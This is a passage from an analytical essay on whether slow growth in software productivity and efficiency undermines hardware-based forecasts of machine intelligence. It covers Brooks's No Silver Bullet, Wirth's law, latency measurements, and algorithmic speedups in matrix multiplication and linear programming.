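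Much of the software half of the table rests on assumptions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) created the official price indexes when it began to treat software as investment in 1999, and its *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (2000) explains how. For software that firms wrote themselves, BEA tracked the cost of programmers and supplies and assumed that productivity never changed, so the index rose by 4.1% a year from 1959 to 1998. For custom software, BEA averaged this index with the one for packaged software, using arbitrary weights of 75% and 25%.

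BEA later assumed that productivity in custom and in-house work improved half as fast as in packaged software, and Byrne and Corrado kept that assumption. The change altered BEA's estimates for earlier years. In the 2000 version, the price of software that businesses wrote for themselves rose by 2% a year from 1992 to 1998. In the current version, it fell by nearly 2% in total over those six years. Neither version is evidence for or against slow growth in programmers' productivity, because each relies on an assumption about that growth.

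The early figures for packaged software have a different fault. BEA had no usable software prices from before 1985, so it assumed that they changed each year by 60% as much as computer prices, which makes comparing that series with hardware circular. From 1985 it had actual prices for spreadsheets and word processors. In BEA's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, the price of packaged software fell from 756 in 1985 to 196 in 2000 and 94 in 2020, with 2017 set at 100. It halved about every eight years before 2000 and took about 19 years to halve afterwards. Byrne and Corrado think the official index understates the decline, but they based their correction on studies of desktop programs and noted that nobody had studied server or mainframe software prices.

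### One program, a million copies

Packaged software became cheaper largely because companies sold more copies. BEA gave this explanation, pointing to the growing number of personal computers in business use. If a program costs $10 million to write, 1,000 buyers must each pay $10,000 to cover the cost, but a million buyers need to pay only $10 each. The price falls a thousandfold even though the programmers work no faster.

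Function points per hour don't change in this example, since the team wrote one program in either case. So output per hour is better for estimating how long a new program will take to write, and price is better for estimating what it will cost each user.

Moravec's $1,000 was the price of the hardware for one machine, and every additional machine needs its own hardware. An AI program, however, can be written once and copied. If it cost $100 billion to write and 100 million people bought it, the software would add $1,000 to the price of each machine. Slow growth in software productivity therefore need not make machine intelligence expensive.

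Slow software development could still delay machine intelligence, because someone has to finish the software before it can be copied. A developer who expects a huge market can afford to hire more programmers, but QSM found that adding staff to large projects raises costs, damages quality and shortens the schedule little if at all. The ability to copy software therefore weakens the objection about its cost much more than the objection about how long it takes to develop.

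Copying can still affect the date indirectly. A software library saves work for every later team, and cheaper computers bring in more buyers, who pay for more software development. American business and government spending on software rose from $1 billion in 1966 to $159 billion in 1998. BEA's index for the cost of programmers and their supplies rose by only about 4% a year, so most of the increase must have bought more software work. Total output can grow quickly even when output per person grows slowly. If a program could do a programmer's job, each copy would add to the workforce for the price of the hardware it ran on, and output per human hour would be a poor guide to how fast anyone could produce software.

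### How well the slow-growth premise holds

The critics were right about the labour of writing new programs. In the better records, its productivity grew somewhere between zero and 3% a year up to about 2020, before AI coding tools came into wide use. At Kurzweil's rate, Finnish productivity would have become three to five times as high over the 10 to 14 years between the two groups of projects, but it rose by a third. His estimate could be right only if the Finnish counts missed most of the improvement.

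The records probably understate productivity growth. Function points barely reflect improvements in quality, and no large database tracks reuse well enough to show how much labour it saved. True growth could well have been several points a year higher than the records suggest. Even at 6% a year, though, productivity would take 12 years to double, four times as long as computer prices took to halve. The reported falls in productivity deserve less weight, because they are hard to explain without changes in the mix of projects or in how people counted.

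The evidence is also thinner for the 2010s. The Finnish data stop in 2003, ISBSG's report in 2009 and Reifer's in 2010, which leaves mainly QSM's index and official price series that depend on assumed productivity. The records don't cover a representative range of software either. Banks and insurers account for 356 of the 602 Finnish projects, and QSM's long-run sample consists of business systems such as payroll, billing and inventory. The records are therefore good evidence about how quickly people write business software, but much weaker evidence about fields such as speech recognition, where the programs in Kurzweil's example improved far faster.

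## Brooks's argument that no single tool brings a tenfold gain

The best-known explanation of why programmers' output grows slowly comes from Fred Brooks, the former IBM manager. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) looked ten years ahead and saw "no single development, in either technology or management technique" that promised by itself even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity. The title compares the bullet that kills a werewolf to what managers wanted, something that would make software costs fall as fast as hardware costs.

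Brooks's thesis covers the gain from any single development within one decade. In the same paper, he expected that a disciplined effort to develop and spread the many innovations already under way would bring a tenfold gain. If that took ten years, productivity would double every three years, about as fast as computer prices halved in Byrne and Corrado's figures. In the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects, Brooks (1995) conceded that this forecast looked, if anything, too optimistic. Finnish productivity rose by only about a third over a similar length of time.

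Brooks also thought the nature of software made it unlikely that any invention would ever do for programming what transistors and integrated circuits had done for hardware. Because this claim has no time limit, it matters more than the ten-year thesis for forecasts that look 30 years ahead.

Brooks regarded the speed of hardware progress as the anomaly. He wrote that no other technology since civilization began had improved its price-performance a millionfold in 30 years. He attributed this to computer manufacturing changing from an assembly industry, where workers join parts together, into a process industry, where a factory forms a whole circuit at once. If he was right, the gap between hardware and software progress that critics point to mostly reflects how unusual hardware is.

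### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks used terms from Aristotle to divide the difficulties of software into essential ones, which are inherent in software, and accidental ones, which come from how software is made at a given time. ("Accidental" here is closer to "incidental" than to "by chance".) The essence of a program is a set of interlocking concepts: its data, the relationships among them, its algorithms and the ways its functions call one another. These stay the same whatever language the programmer uses. For example, someone writing a payroll system in any language has to work out how overtime affects pension contributions, but only someone using a low-level language has to remember which memory location holds the overtime figure.

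He gave four reasons why the essential part is hard, and considered complexity the most serious. When two parts of a program are alike, a programmer merges them into one subroutine, so the parts that remain are all different. A larger program therefore has more kinds of parts, whereas a taller building can repeat the same floor. Many of a program's parts also interact, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten parts to 4,950 with a hundred. As a result, people on a large project struggle to explain their work to one another, nobody can list every state the program might reach, and a new function has side effects elsewhere. Physicists made progress by ignoring complications that did not matter to the phenomenon they were studying. Programmers seldom can, because the customer needs the program to handle those complications.

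Software must also conform to things other people designed, such as the rules of institutions and the interfaces of existing systems. These differ only because different people made them, so no unifying theory covers them, and redesigning the program does not remove them.

The next difficulty is changeability. Users who like a program invent new uses for it, and a successful program outlives the machine it was written for. Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, later based a defence of Brooks's whole thesis on this point. He examined a range of methods and tools in *The Inevitable Pain of Software Development* and argued that each has a step that programmers find painful and put off, generally the one where the method meets requirements that keep changing.

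Software is also invisible. An architect's floor plan makes contradictions obvious, but a program has no natural shape to draw. A full diagram would need several overlapping networks to show the order in which steps run, the flow of data, and the dependencies between parts. This makes a design hard for one person to think through and even harder to explain to colleagues.

Lanier later asked whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because people make mistakes, and he supported the first answer only with metaphors from biology. Brooks's four properties support it better, but they would not all apply equally to machine intelligence. Conformity and changeability come from the institutions and machines around a program, so they probably most affect the business systems that make up most of the project records. Complexity would affect any mind that people programmed by hand.

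### Deriving the tenfold limit

Brooks thought the great advances in programming had all removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages let programmers work with operations and data types instead of bits and registers, and by most accounts raised productivity at least fivefold. Time-sharing let programmers see results while the work was still fresh in their minds, instead of handing in a job and waiting. Unix and Interlisp provided shared libraries and file formats that made programs easy to use together. Each advance also had a limit. For example, once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second, people don't notice any further improvement.

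The limit on future tools follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a program takes one unit of labour, and a share *a* of that labour is accidental. A perfect tool that removes all the accidental work leaves 1 − *a*, so the same labour now produces

1 / (1 − *a*)

times as much. If half the work is accidental, even a perfect tool only doubles output. If nine-tenths is accidental, a perfect tool multiplies output by ten. Real tools leave some accidental work behind, so in practice a tenfold gain needs *a* to be above 0.9. For a tool that makes the accidental work *s* times faster, the gain is

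1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

which is much smaller at the values that matter.

| Accidental share of the work | Gain if a tool removes all of it | Gain if a tool makes it ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 20 times | 6.9 times |

By the same formula, if high-level languages raised productivity fivefold, at least 80% of programmers' earlier effort must have been accidental. Suppose it was 90%. A 100-hour job would then have fallen to 20 hours, 10 of them essential, and the accidental share would have dropped from 90% to 50%. Because a large gain shrinks the accidental share in this way, it makes the next large gain harder.

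The argument therefore depends on the size of *a*. In 1995 Brooks put it at "about half or less", and said that this was only his opinion. He called the share a question of fact that measurement could in principle settle, and noted that none of his critics had claimed it was as high as nine-tenths. That is some evidence that the share is lower, since many of them were selling methods and had a strong motive to claim it was that high, but it doesn't replace a measurement.

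Another weakness of the formula is its assumption that essential work takes as long as it did before the tool arrived. Brooks himself thought that clients cannot specify a modern program correctly until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended rapid prototyping. If a tool makes coding much faster, a team can build five prototypes in the time one used to take, and may find out much sooner what the client wants. Removing accidental work would then shorten the essential work too, and the gain could exceed the formula's limit, though nobody in this debate estimated by how much.

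The same arithmetic applies to reliability if *a* is the share of failures caused by mistakes in expressing a design. Brooks thought this share was small too, and called syntax errors "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems.

Brooks also applied the argument to hardware. Programmers' workstations already handled editing well, and although compiling could have been quicker, thinking would still be the main activity of a programmer's day on a machine ten times faster. This is good support for the claim that faster hardware does not cure slow software development when the machine's job is to edit and compile what a person has already thought out. But Moravec expected faster machines to find by trial and error what no programmer had thought out.

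### Why Brooks expected little from AI

By 1986 many people expected AI to bring the tenfold gain. Brooks disagreed, and began with two definitions of AI from *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned in 1985 from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. The first definition is the use of computers to solve problems that previously needed human intelligence. The second is a particular set of techniques, in which programmers study human experts and copy their rules of thumb. Parnas complained that the meaning of the first definition shifts, because people stop calling a program AI once they understand how it works. He could find no body of technology unique to the field, and thought most of the work applied only to the particular problem being solved.

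Brooks agreed. Speech recognition had little in common with image recognition, and neither resembled the rule-based programs, so he could not see how progress in recognising speech or images would change programming. He also wrote that the hard part of building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

These arguments have aged differently. Techniques did transfer poorly between problems in 1986, but by the 2020s engineers were using closely related kinds of trained network for speech, images and program code, so that argument no longer holds. The argument about deciding what to say still has defenders. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) and *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) both apply it to AI coding tools, arguing that the tools reduce accidental work but people still have to understand the problem. But it works only against AI that helps with expression.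 On Parnas's broader definition, AI could include a program that helps to decide what to build, since that is a problem that needs human intelligence. Brooks had good grounds for thinking that no such program was close in 1986, but they concerned the state of AI at the time, and the essential difficulties do not make such a program impossible.

Brooks took expert systems more seriously. An expert system keeps a general-purpose inference engine, which draws conclusions, separate from its rules about one subject. He thought this separation was the technology's most important advance, because engineers could improve one engine for many uses and keep the messy details of each application in a uniform rule base. He imagined an adviser for testing software that would begin as little more than a pilot's checklist and grow more specific as programmers added rules about the system under test.

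Brooks predicted that the greatest benefit of expert systems would be to give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best. The obstacle was turning that wisdom into rules, because a developer has to find articulate experts who know why they do what they do, and then extract what they know. "The essential prerequisite for building an expert system is to have an expert", he wrote. Keeping the rules up to date later proved costly as well.

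Brooks may have underrated how much there was to gain from spreading good practice. His own book cites a study in which very good professional programmers were ten times as productive as poor ones with the same training and experience. A tool that closed that gap would make the weakest programmers ten times as productive, but the average gain would be much smaller. His answer was that training and method can turn poor designers into good ones, but that great designs come from great designers. That judgement about people does not follow from the arithmetic.

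Automatic programming means generating a program from a statement of the problem. Parnas said the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the ones then available, because the user usually has to specify the method of solution rather than the problem. Brooks allowed some exceptions, such as generators for sorting programs and systems for solving differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem, many solution methods are known, and analysts have worked out explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard to imagine how the technique could extend to ordinary software, where such neat problems are rare. Language models now write programs from English descriptions of problems that have none of these properties, so he was wrong about what was conceivable, though their effect on productivity is not yet settled.

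### The replies of Cox and Harel

Most of the replies Brooks received accepted his arguments and then announced an exception, which the writer had usually invented. Two deserve more attention.

Brad Cox, in *There Is a Silver Bullet* (1990), argued that the solution was a change of culture. Cox had co-founded a company that sold ready-made software components. He pointed out that nobody building a house would buy plumbing made entirely of unique, custom parts, yet programmers routinely worked that way. He wanted a market in standard, interchangeable components, and compared it with the change from hand-fitted guns to guns with interchangeable parts. The gunsmiths' customers, above all the United States War Department, brought about that change, rather than the gunsmiths themselves, by paying for it over nearly 50 years.

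That timescale makes Cox's argument compatible with Brooks's thesis, which covers only ten years. Cox also acknowledged that even with the best tools of the day, his company struggled to design really reusable components, document them, keep them working on new machines, and sell them to programmers who preferred to write everything themselves.

Brooks replied in 1995, in the chapter "'No Silver Bullet' Refired". He agreed enthusiastically that reusing components was a good attack on the essential difficulties, since the best way to deal with the difficulty of building something is not to build it. He objected only that Cox had misread him as blaming how programmers worked and saying there was no hope.

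The figures Brooks collected on reuse were modest. Capers Jones, the measurement specialist, reported that experienced programmers drew about 30% of their code from private libraries, and that companies were aiming for 75%. If reusing code took no effort, these shares would multiply output by 1.4 and 4. But the consultant Ed Yourdon estimated that a reusable component takes twice as much effort to build as a one-off, and Brooks thought three times. At Brooks's figure, a component saves work only from its fourth use. Programmers also have to learn what is available, and some libraries already had more than 3,000 components. Reuse has since spread widely, and the project records capture little of it, so Cox was probably closer to the truth over the long run than those records suggest.

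David Harel of the Weizmann Institute in Israel attacked Brooks's reasoning in a 1992 article, *Biting the Silver Bullet*. He found Brooks too pessimistic and attributed this to three choices: separating essence sharply from accident, judging each proposed tool in isolation, and looking only ten years ahead. He also wrote that the same argument, made in 1952, would have seemed just as convincing but would have been proved wrong over the next 25 years.

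Brooks answered Harel that nobody could have made the argument in 1952, because accidental difficulties obviously took up most of the effort then. He also corrected Harel's description of 1950s programs as small and written by one person. In 1952 a program written by about eight people was processing the American census, and by 1957 an air-defence system of 75,000 instructions was running at 30 sites.

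The correction is fair, but the main answer relies partly on hindsight. Choosing memory locations looks accidental now because compilers do it, but a programmer in 1952 might have considered it part of the craft. If people recognise work as accidental only after a tool has taken it over, then estimates of *a* will tend to be too low in every period, including 1995. Brooks's thesis depends on such an estimate, and Harel's thought experiment is a good reason to treat it as tentative.

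Brooks thought it was fair to judge each tool separately because the inventors had made extravagant claims for each one on its own. But by his own figures, the combined effort he believed in would have to achieve a great deal. If half the work is accidental, removing all of it leaves half the original labour. To reach a tenfold gain, buying components, prototyping, growing programs in small steps and training better designers must then cut the essential half to a fifth of its size.

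Brooks explained the ten-year limit by saying that predictions had never been much good beyond a decade, and that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". That gain would be a doubling every 12 years, or about 6% a year, which is twice the rate in the better project records.

Harel was still optimistic nine years later. In *From Play-In Scenarios to Code* (2001), he reported that commercial tools could generate finished code from diagrams of how a system should behave, and that for many systems that respond to events, such as lifts, the code was good enough to use. This removes accidental work. Getting from what the customer wants to a correct diagram still depended on guidelines and human skill, as Brooks would have predicted, though Harel proposed ways of automating much of it. One of his examples shows how hard it is to state requirements. The standard charts for describing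 a system's behaviour specified only what might happen, so a system that did nothing would satisfy them. He and his colleagues had extended the charts to specify what must happen. The extended charts help with the essential part of the work, and are evidence that tools for it are possible.

### What the thesis needs before it bears on AI dates

Brooks wrote about human programmers, and his paper does not forecast when machines will match human intelligence. Critics of hardware-driven forecasts need further assumptions to use it as evidence.

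Taken literally, Brooks's ten-year thesis hardly constrains the forecasts. It allows a single tool to bring a ninefold gain every decade, which would raise productivity 729-fold in three decades. Kurzweil assumed a 32-fold rise over the same period, which the thesis does not exclude. The evidence against his assumption comes from the measurements of slow growth.

The limit of 1/(1 − *a*) is more useful to the critics because it has no time limit. If half the work is accidental and the rest takes as long as ever, better tools for expressing programs can at most double output. But the limit applies to output per programmer. Whether it delays machine intelligence depends on how much software has to be written and how many people are writing it, and Brooks estimated neither.

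The critic must also assume that people have to work out the content of an intelligent machine themselves. Brooks called the brain "intricate beyond mapping, powerful beyond imitation" and said its secret was that it is grown, not built. But he recommended that programmers grow software by getting a bare skeleton running and adding one function at a time, so people still decided on every piece. If a machine learns most of its content from examples, as Kurzweil expected, the essential work left for people is to design the learning procedure, choose the examples and define success. That may be hard, but it could be a far smaller job than working out the content themselves.

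Finally, Brooks's argument holds only if machines cannot do the essential work. In 1986 the work that tools could not do was the work that required thought. Once a machine can do some of the thinking, the limit on output per person depends on the share of the work that people still have to do. If that share is one-twentieth, the limit is twentyfold. Brooks's limit therefore cannot show that machines will be unable to think like programmers, because that is one of its premises. It can show only how much AI that still lacks this ability will speed up the people trying to build AI that has it.

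## Wirth's law: how software uses up faster hardware

Brooks dealt with how long it takes to write a program. Hardware-driven forecasts also depend on how fast the program runs, and people had complained before Lanier that programs were using up each gain in hardware speed.

The best-known statement of this complaint is "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster", from *A Plea for Lean Software*, a 1995 article by Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the Pascal language. Programmers call it Wirth's law, though Wirth credited it to Martin Reiser, who had written a book about one of Wirth's systems. Wirth offered it partly as a joke and said that nobody can prove or refute laws of this kind.

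### Wirth's argument for lean software

Wirth compared programs from about 1970 with their 1995 descendants. A text editor had once needed 8,000 bytes of storage, and program editors now needed 100 times as much. An operating system had fit in 8,000 bytes and a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, in 32 kilobytes, but by 1995 both required megabytes. In his view the new programs still did the same basic jobs, since windows and icons don't change the task of inserting or moving text. He claimed that they would be unusable if hardware had not become a thousand times faster.

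These figures measure size, and Wirth gave no running times. If an editor's work grew a hundredfold along with its size, it would still finish in a tenth of the time on a machine a thousand times faster. His evidence suggests that programs used up much of the improvement in hardware, which is a weaker claim than Reiser's.

Wirth mostly blamed time pressure. The first product on the market usually beats a better one that comes later, so designers add and patch when they should simplify. Vendors also built almost any feature users wanted into a single program, so each customer paid for all the features and used few of them. Customers had trouble telling essential features from pleasant ones, and cheap hardware made the cost of the extra features less noticeable. Like Brooks, he attributed cheaper hardware mainly to better manufacturing, which does little for software because software is all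 design.

To show that software could be smaller, Wirth and his colleague Jürg Gutknecht built Oberon, a complete system for workstations, between 1986 and 1989. It had a file system, a window manager, networking, a compiler and several editors. The core, including the compiler and text editor, took up less than 200 kilobytes. They left out whatever they thought inessential, so the basic system handled only text. Programmers could add modules later. An email module, for example, reused the core's text editing and loaded only when needed. Wirth concluded that the runaway growth of software is avoidable.

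Wirth put the effort of building Oberon at about five man-years, which he considered a small fraction of the usual amount. According to Dercuano's *A review of Wirth's Project Oberon book*, the core system has 12,277 lines of code. If most of the five man-years went into that code, the pair wrote between one and two lines an hour, compared with an average of more than four for the business projects in QSM's records. The comparison is rough, because systems software is harder than payroll software and the two men designed their own programming language as well. Still, it suggests that Oberon took little effort because it was small, and that the two men weren't unusually fast.

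In *Episode 56* of the podcast Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programmers, which is about Wirth's article, the programmer Graham Lee objects that Oberon had no customers and no market to reach. Two academics could ignore the pressures that Wirth blamed, and Wirth never explained how a company could do the same. So Oberon is good evidence that lean software is possible, but not that the industry will produce it.

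### Typing delay from 1977 to 2017

The engineer Dan Luu suspected, as Lanier had, that computers had become slower to respond to a keypress, and he tested the idea with high-speed cameras. He timed the gap between a key starting to move and the screen finishing its update, with each computer close to its default settings. The Mac Observer printed his results for 21 combinations of computer, screen and operating system, including these:

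| Computer | Year | Clock speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 1 MHz | 30 ms |
| Symbolics 3620 workstation | 1986 | 5 MHz | 300 ms |
| iMac G4 with OS 9 | 2002 | 800 MHz | 70 ms |
| iMac G4 with OS X | 2002 | 800 MHz | 120 ms |
| Custom PC, 165 Hz screen | 2014 | 3,500 MHz | 50 ms |
| PowerSpec G405 with Linux, 60 Hz screen | 2017 | 4,200 MHz | 90 ms |
| PowerSpec G405 with Linux | 2017 | 4,200 MHz | 170 ms |
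| PowerSpec G405 with Windows | 2017 | 4,200 MHz | 200 ms |

The median delay between pressing a key and seeing the result on screen was 60 ms for the seven machines from 1993 or earlier and 100 ms for the twelve setups from 2014 or later. Luu tested whatever machines he came across, and the slowest dates from 1986, so this is weak evidence that delays steadily worsened. But it's striking that they did not shrink, given that a modern gaming machine had 500,000 times as many transistors as the Apple 2.

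Comparing the two iMac results is the fairest test of software, since only the operating system changed. The PowerSpec's 200 ms delay is partly due to its default graphics, which refreshed the screen only 30 times a second. A cheap video card that doubled the refresh rate cut the delay under Linux by almost half.

Luu explains the delay using Andy Matuschak's sketch of the iPhone's software. Matuschak, a former Apple engineer, warned that his memory of it was out of date. The touch panel checks for a finger perhaps 120 times a second, so a touch can go undetected for up to 8 ms. The operating system then hands the event to a process that works out which app should receive it. The app finishes its current work, handles the event, and sends drawing instructions to another process. That process draws the picture into a block of memory called a buffer, which the screen displays at a later refresh.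 At each handoff, the processor may run other work first. On the Apple IIe, a simple program writes a typed character straight into display memory.

Matuschak put the computation at a few milliseconds, so most of the delay is waiting, and a faster processor shortens it very little. This counts against Kurzweil's reply to Lanier that the delay comes from users' appetite for new functions. Typing delay is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power software wastes. So is Lanier's overnight indexing job, which a slow disk connection probably explains.

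### How much speed one program can recover

Measuring how much speed software wastes requires running the same calculation on the same machine with a better-written program. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues did this for matrix multiplication in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020). According to Mytton, in *Paper notes*, a four-line Python program ran 47 times faster after the researchers rewrote it in C, and 62,806 times faster than the original after they fitted it fully to the hardware. They argued that transistors cannot shrink much further, so future gains in speed will have to come from software, algorithms and chip design.

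*Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk*, by co-author Schardl (2024), gives a teaching version with slightly different factors. The task is to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on a machine with 18 processor cores.

| Version | Running time | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 s | 8.8 times | 9 |
| C | 1,156 s | 2.1 times | 18 |
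| Loops in a better order | 178 s | 6.5 times | 118 |
| Compiler's optimiser switched on | 54.6 s | 3.3 times | 385 |
| All 18 cores in use | 3.04 s | 18 times | 6,921 |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 s | 2.3 times | 16,197 |
| Compiler told to use vector instructions | 0.70 s | 1.9 times | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 s | 1.8 times | 53,292 |

Python is slow here because an interpreter decodes each step while the program runs, whereas a C compiler does that work beforehand. The order of the loops matters because the processor fetches memory in blocks of neighbouring numbers. A program that reads along a row uses the whole block, while one that reads down a column uses one number and discards the rest. Splitting the matrices into square blocks also reduces memory accesses, because the program uses each number it has fetched many times. Computing one row of the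 answer, which has 4,096 numbers, takes about 16.8 million memory accesses, but computing a 64 by 64 block, which has just as many numbers, takes only about 530,000. Vector instructions carry out several multiplications at once.

All nine versions perform the same 137 billion additions and multiplications, so none of the gain comes from a better algorithm, though better algorithms bring further gains. Switching from Python to C made the program only 18 times faster. Removing waste from the ordinary C program made it about 2,900 times faster again.

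A 53,292-fold speedup is nearly 16 doublings, or about 23 years of hardware progress at 18 months each. But it can happen only once, because the fastest version already ran at 42% of the machine's theoretical peak. Perfect code could be at most 2.4 times faster.

Matrix multiplication is also an extreme case. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a post by developers of a faster Python, warns that Python is so unsuited to the problem that the speedup factors are very exaggerated. Schardl adds that most programs are much harder to spread over many cores. Other examples still show large gains. *HPC with Python* (van Zon, 2026), a scientific computing course, reports that a simulation took 1,137 seconds in Python and under 2 seconds in C++ or Fortran. Computer Enhance, a programming course, made a loop that only adds numbers more than 8,000 times faster. These are all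 heavy calculations, and a program that spends its time waiting for a disk or a network would gain far less.

### Whether users chose the waste

Many programmers would say this is not a decline, because they gave up speed for something they wanted more. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture at MIT, Leiserson (2018) lists properties that matter more than speed, including correctness, reliability and ease of maintenance, and says programmers give up performance to get them. When he asked the students for examples, they began with deadlines and cost. In 1974, the computer scientist Donald Knuth advised programmers to forget about small efficiencies about 97% of the time, because chasing them made programs harder to debug and maintain (quoted in slides on cr.yp.to, 2015).

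The labour records support this view. Computing became cheaper much faster than programmers became more productive, so it made sense to use more computing power to save labour. Someone who needs to run van Zon's simulation ten times will wait about three hours for the Python version, so a C++ version isn't worth writing if it takes an extra day.

This trade-off is worse when the people who save the labour aren't the people who wait. If a programmer saves a week of work by leaving a program slower, and each of its million users waits an extra second a day, together they lose about 280 hours every day. They may well notice the delay, since Ink & Switch, a research lab, thinks many people can probably detect typing delays of less than 100 ms. But buyers have little power to punish slow software because, as Lee argues, they can't judge a program's quality before they try it.

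Some of the waste seems unintentional. Luu had earlier measured delay in terminals, the windows where programmers type commands. Public benchmarks had covered only how much text a terminal could print per second, so developers had worked on that. After he published figures for delay, some of them looked for unnecessary buffering and removed it. Cases like this one come from neglect, but I think the trade explains most of the lost speed.

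### What the law implies for forecast dates

If a program wastes a factor *w* of a computer's speed, and hardware doubles in speed every *T* years, the waste delays the moment when the program runs fast enough by

*T* × log₂ *w*

A fixed amount of waste delays a forecast date only once, for the same reason that errors in Moravec's brain figure had little effect on his date. Wirth's law could delay the date forever only if the waste kept doubling as fast as the hardware and nobody removed it.

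Whether anyone removes the inefficiency depends on the size of the computing bill. Suppose $1 million of programmers' time would make a program ten times faster. A company that spends $100,000 a year running the program would need 11 years to recover the cost, while one that spends $1 billion a year would recover it in about ten hours. Smaller savings can be worth paying for when customers would otherwise leave. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a forum post, describes a recommendation program that took about a second to run, long enough to delay a web page. Rewriting it in C cut the time to under 10 ms.

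Neural networks are a favourable case because they spend most of their computation on matrix multiplication. Intel has a strong interest in making its chips look fast, and its library took 0.41 seconds on Schardl's task, almost the same as the best hand-written version. A researcher can call such a library with one line of Python, which is slow but performs little of the computation. Forecasters can therefore assume fairly safely that an AI program will use hardware well for the core calculation.

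Their case is weaker for everything around it. Luu mentions a networking improvement in large data centres that cut the time to reach data on another machine from milliseconds to microseconds. Early versions easily took tens of person-years to get right. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues expected gains of this sort to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

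Inefficient code also does more harm while researchers are still looking for a method that works. They have little reason to tune a program they may soon throw away, so their experiments run slowly. Moravec's model depends on trial and error, and experimental code that runs ten times slower than it could allows a tenth as many trials on the same machines. Speeding up the code takes programmers' time that could go into new trials.

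## How far better algorithms have matched better hardware

Rewriting a program to suit its machine, as Leiserson and colleagues did with matrix multiplication, speeds it up by removing waste, but this works only once. Researchers can also speed up programs by finding better algorithms, and for some problems they have kept doing so for decades. Lanier doubted that computer science was improving as fast as hardware. Researchers can test this for program speed by timing programs.

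### Separating the two gains

Programs and computers improve together, so comparing a running time from 1990 with one from 2020 gives only the combined gain. To separate the two gains, researchers run an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine. Suppose the old program takes 1,000 seconds on the old machine and 50 on the new one, while the new program takes 100 seconds on the old machine and 5 on the new one. Better hardware has made the computation 20 times faster, the better algorithm has made it 10 times faster, and together they have made it 200 times faster.

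Old programs often can't use several processor cores or a large memory, and new ones may not run on old machines. Many researchers therefore measure the algorithmic gain by timing the old and new programs on one modern machine, and estimate the hardware gain separately.

### From 82 years to one minute

The best-known example comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The example concerns linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest or most profitable plan when every cost and limit is proportional to the quantities involved. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make with limited machines and materials.

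Martin Grötschel, an optimisation specialist in Berlin, had told the council about a production-planning model. With the computers and algorithms of 1988 it would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about a minute. Since 82 years is about 43 million minutes, the total gain was 43 million, which Grötschel split as follows:

1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms) = 43 million

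Over 15 years, the hardware factor means a doubling every 18 months, and the algorithmic factor a doubling in slightly less than a year.

The 82-year figure is an estimate. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) gives timings for what appears to be the same model, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Robert Bixby helped create CPLEX and Gurobi, two leading commercial programs for solving such problems. On a single Pentium 4 computer, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a 43,500-fold speedup on the same hardware. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for the slower machines of 1988 gives 82 years, so the algorithmic factor seems to be measured and the hardware factor a round estimate.

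Grötschel's example is far from typical, and Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought he had very likely chosen it because the gain was large. She also reports Bixby's broader figures for linear programming up to about 2004, a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms and a 1,600-fold gain from hardware. The planning model therefore gained about 13 times as much from algorithms as linear programs in general, but even the general gain from algorithms was about twice the gain from hardware.

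Progress then slowed. Bixby wrote in 2015 that linear-programming algorithms had improved little since 2004.

### Integer programming

Many planning problems need whole-number answers. For example, an airline can't assign 2.4 aircraft to a route. A solver for these problems, called integer programs, first ignores the whole-number rule and gets an answer such as 2.4. It then splits the problem into two cases, one with at most two aircraft and one with at least three, and repeats the process on each. It drops any case that can't beat the best whole-number plan found so far. The number of cases can grow very large, so a method that eliminates them early can save a great deal of computation.

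Bixby measured a 29,530-fold speedup between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), almost a factor of ten came in a single step in 1998, when the programmers added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published a cutting-plane algorithm in the 1950s, and Bixby describes the 1998 step as mining a theoretical backlog. Part of the software gain therefore came from ideas that had gone some 40 years without a good implementation.

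Adding Gurobi's improvements since 2009 brings Bixby's total speedup to more than 1.1 million times since 1991, or 1.8 times a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar rate, a doubling every 13 months for 21 years. Bixby said a then-current solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a then-current machine.

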